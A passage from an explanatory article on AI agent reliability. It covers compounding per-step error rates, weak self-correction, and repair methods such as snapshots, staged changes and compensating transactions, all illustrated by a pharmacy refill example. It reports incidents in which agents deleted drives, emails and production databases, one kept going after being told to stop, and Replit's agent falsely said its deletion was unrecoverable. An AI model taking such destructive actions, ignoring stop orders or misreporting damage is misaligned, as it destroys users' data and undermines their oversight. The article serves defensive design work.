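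The false address and the note that caused the change stay in the record after the reset, even if someone cancels this month's order. Next month's agent will start on a clean desktop and read the same note.

Account permissions are more useful here than in the wrong-patient case. A refill agent rarely needs to change an address, so the pharmacy can withdraw that permission without much disruption. It could also treat a recently changed address like a changed bank account, and hold orders until someone has phoned the patient on a number the agent can't edit.

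### The arithmetic of long tasks

Each of these refills went wrong at one decision, and a longer task has more decisions to get wrong. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the usual formula with its assumptions. If each of *N* steps fails independently with probability ε, and the task succeeds only if every step does, then

P(success) = (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN)

An agent that succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps, as in Garman's example of 1,000 loops. At 99% per step, the chance is the same after only 100 steps, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, the agent could fail only about once in 9,500 steps.

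At the 99.9% rate, about 99.1% of the pharmacy's nine-action refills would succeed, and the chance of a night of 60 refills without any error is about 58%. But a mistake in one refill needn't affect the other 59, so the number of refills the pharmacy would have to repair, roughly one every two nights, is more useful than the chance of a perfect night. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides up work on a much larger scale, with separate model calls for small subtasks.

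The assumption that errors are independent is strong because errors often share a cause. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it encounters an unfamiliar layout and fails 1% of its steps. Its average error rate is 0.1% per step, yet it completes about 90% of its 1,000-step runs without an error.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on chains of dependent API calls, compares their real results with those expected if errors were independent. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 94.9% of the segments attempted one at a time. With independent errors, it would have about a 35% chance of passing a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from more lenient grading of chains, because the benchmark checks only the end of a chain and the earlier results that later steps depend on, and the rest may come from real competence.

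The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it noticed and repaired half its errors in time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to about 61%. If it repaired nine in ten, the chance would be about 90%.

Agents don't seem to be good at correcting their own errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. Agents did sometimes change their plans after a problem, but no response fully removed the original error. These figures can't show how often agents recover, because the sample excludes runs that succeeded after an agent fixed its only mistake. An AI model annotated the runs, and the paper reports no measure of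 its agreement with human annotators.

One mistake can also lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this self-conditioning, and estimates that about 20%, 33% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that poor recovery may make long runs fail faster than a constant error rate predicts. Poor recovery alone wouldn't have this effect, because the formula already assumes that agents never recover. Self-conditioning wouldn't either, because it begins after the first error, when the formula already counts the run as failed. For runs to fail faster than the formula predicts, the agent would have to become more error-prone before its first mistake, perhaps because the model handles a long history poorly. The 37% figure therefore shows why small error rates matter, but it doesn't reliably predict how any particular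 agent will perform.

### What agents have deleted

The best-documented accidents mostly involve agents that write code or run commands. Individual accidents can't establish how often agents fail, but they do show what the failures affect. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records a user's report from November 2025 that Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, erased his entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files. Recovery largely failed. He would have lost little if the tool had been running on a rented desktop that held only that project.

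A separate machine was less help to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, because the agent running on it had access to her inbox. According to *Incident 1542* (2026) in the same database, the agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini and lost her instruction to ask for approval when it condensed its history. It kept going when she told it to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of messages before she reached the Mac mini.

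*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes a larger loss first-hand. In February 2026, Grigorev was moving a website to AWS with Claude Code and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources using a file that lists what exists. That file was on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of resources he already had. While removing the duplicates, Claude replaced the current file with an older one that described his live course platform. Claude then proposed running Terraform's *destroy* command, and Grigorev allowed it because the explanation sounded logical.

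The command deleted the platform's database and all its automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev calls the incident his fault. Claude had advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate, but he had declined, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

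In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single request also wiped the attached backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had decided on its own that deleting the database would help fix an unrelated problem. Railway recovered all the data. Abdelwahab doesn't explain how, but notes that the company keeps off-site backups for disasters.

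An agent's report of the damage may also be wrong. In July 2025 an agent from the programming tools company Replit deleted records that SaaStr, a community for software businesses, held on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent falsely claimed that the records could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore, according to The Stack.

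None of these accounts cites planted text as the cause. Brandwine of Amazon Security also describes agents that treat deleting a database as a valid step when told to upgrade it (Clubic). Grigorev's agent needed only the access he had given it.

### Repairs beyond the reset

A snapshot is a saved copy of a disk or database at one moment, and restoring it removes every correct change made since then along with the errors. If the agent damages some records at ten in the morning and the pharmacy notices at four, restoring a snapshot from ten would erase six hours of the whole staff's work. It is usually better to restore the snapshot as a separate copy and copy back only the records the agent damaged.

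Snapshots can also be missing when someone needs them. Replit offers customers on its Core plan seven days of history for a live database (*Data recovery*), but the pharmacy may not discover an error until after that. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with the database they were meant to protect. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night a program restores the latest automatic backup and runs a query to check that it works.

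Restoring the agent's own earlier state is riskier. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a developer can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the world. If the pharmacy returns the agent to the moment before it placed an order, the order still exists, but the agent has no memory of it and may order again. Wang and colleagues note that restored agents can repeat payments this way. Attaching the same identifier to every attempt, as for a repeated check-out request, may not prevent this, because the model rewrites the request each time and may change the identifier. The orchestrator could supply the identifier instead, for example from the refill number.

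Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failures. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. They didn't rerun the agents to test these judgments.

Staging a change delays its effect until someone has had a chance to stop it. Railway's customers can collect changes to a project, review them together and discard any before they take effect. Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made through its dashboard, and after the PocketOS incident it extended the delay to deletions requested by programs. The pharmacy's agent could queue its 60 refills overnight, and the program could release them in the morning after checking for mismatched dates of birth and changed addresses. This wouldn't work if the agent needed the wholesaler's confirmation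 number to continue.

A spending limit caps a loss but doesn't prevent it. AWS has previewed a service that lets agents pay for web content and software tools on their own, so a mistake may cost money directly. If the pharmacy let its agent spend $3,000 a night, a misled agent could still waste $9,000 between Friday evening and Monday morning. The limit also doesn't prevent harm from mistakes that cost little, such as $8 worth of the wrong tablets.

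When a task has several lasting effects, developers can pair each step with a compensating transaction, a second step that offsets the first. Database researchers have called this arrangement a saga since 1987, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes how it could work for agents. If a refill reserves tablets, bills the insurer and texts the patient, the pharmacy can reverse it by texting a correction, withdrawing the claim and releasing the tablets, in that order. Steps with no remedy, such as handing over the tablets, need explicit authorization and should come last where possible.

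Undoing an error is harder when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent at a pharmacy wrongly reserves 30 tablets, and a second agent sees the low stock and orders 100 more. Releasing the 30 tablets doesn't cancel the second order, which was correct given what the second agent saw. The pharmacy has to trace what other agents did because of the first mistake.

Compensating for an error through a screen also takes more clicks, which can themselves go wrong. Yang and colleagues tested a prototype called TaskVM, in which the user lists the values that an agent should change and those that must stay the same. A separate call to the model then checks both lists against a new screenshot. In the refill example, the second list could include the older Maria Lopez's record. TaskVM passed every check on 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two ordinary agents. When asked to restore earlier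 values, it succeeded in four of six trials, while the ordinary agents failed in all eight because they had no function for it. TaskVM took more than twice as long as either agent, and the small samples make its advantage uncertain. The checker also used the same model as the agent, so it might misread the screen in the same way.

Recovery tools for agents are still uncommon in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included ways to undo effects outside the machine.

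### One fault on every machine

Machines that start from a shared image can all make the same error, so repairing errors one by one may not be enough. Suppose the administrator saves an image that writes dates with the month first, while the pharmacy program expects the day first. The agent enters 4 March as 3/4, and the program schedules the refill for 3 April. The program rejects 25 March, entered as 3/25, because there is no month 25, so the agent sees an error only when the day is after the 12th. Resetting a machine doesn't help, because the reset restores the faulty setting with the rest of the image.

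If the pharmacy chain's 20 agents each process 60 refills a night, they complete 1,200. At 99.9% success per step, random errors would spoil about 11 of these. If due dates are spread evenly over the month, the date fault would misdate about 440 of them.

A second agent may not catch the fault either. If two agents each misread 1% of forms independently, both will misread the same form only once in 10,000. But two agents from the same pool have the same date setting, so they would agree on the date even if the setting were wrong.

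A faulty instruction spreads the same way, even if every image is correct. The instruction "If two patients match, choose the first" would repeat the Maria Lopez error for every shared name in the chain. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the coordinating agent gave its group a garbled task or a different one, so the agents that answered never received the real question.

The pharmacy can catch many shared faults by first testing each new image and instruction on one machine with invented patients. The test patients should include two with the same name and several with due dates early in the month. The pharmacy should also keep the previous image so that it can switch back quickly. Correcting the image helps only future sessions, so wrong dates already in the database will stay there. If the pharmacy records the image and instruction versions with every refill, it can find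 which refills to check. Otherwise, it may have to check every refill since the last version it knows was sound.
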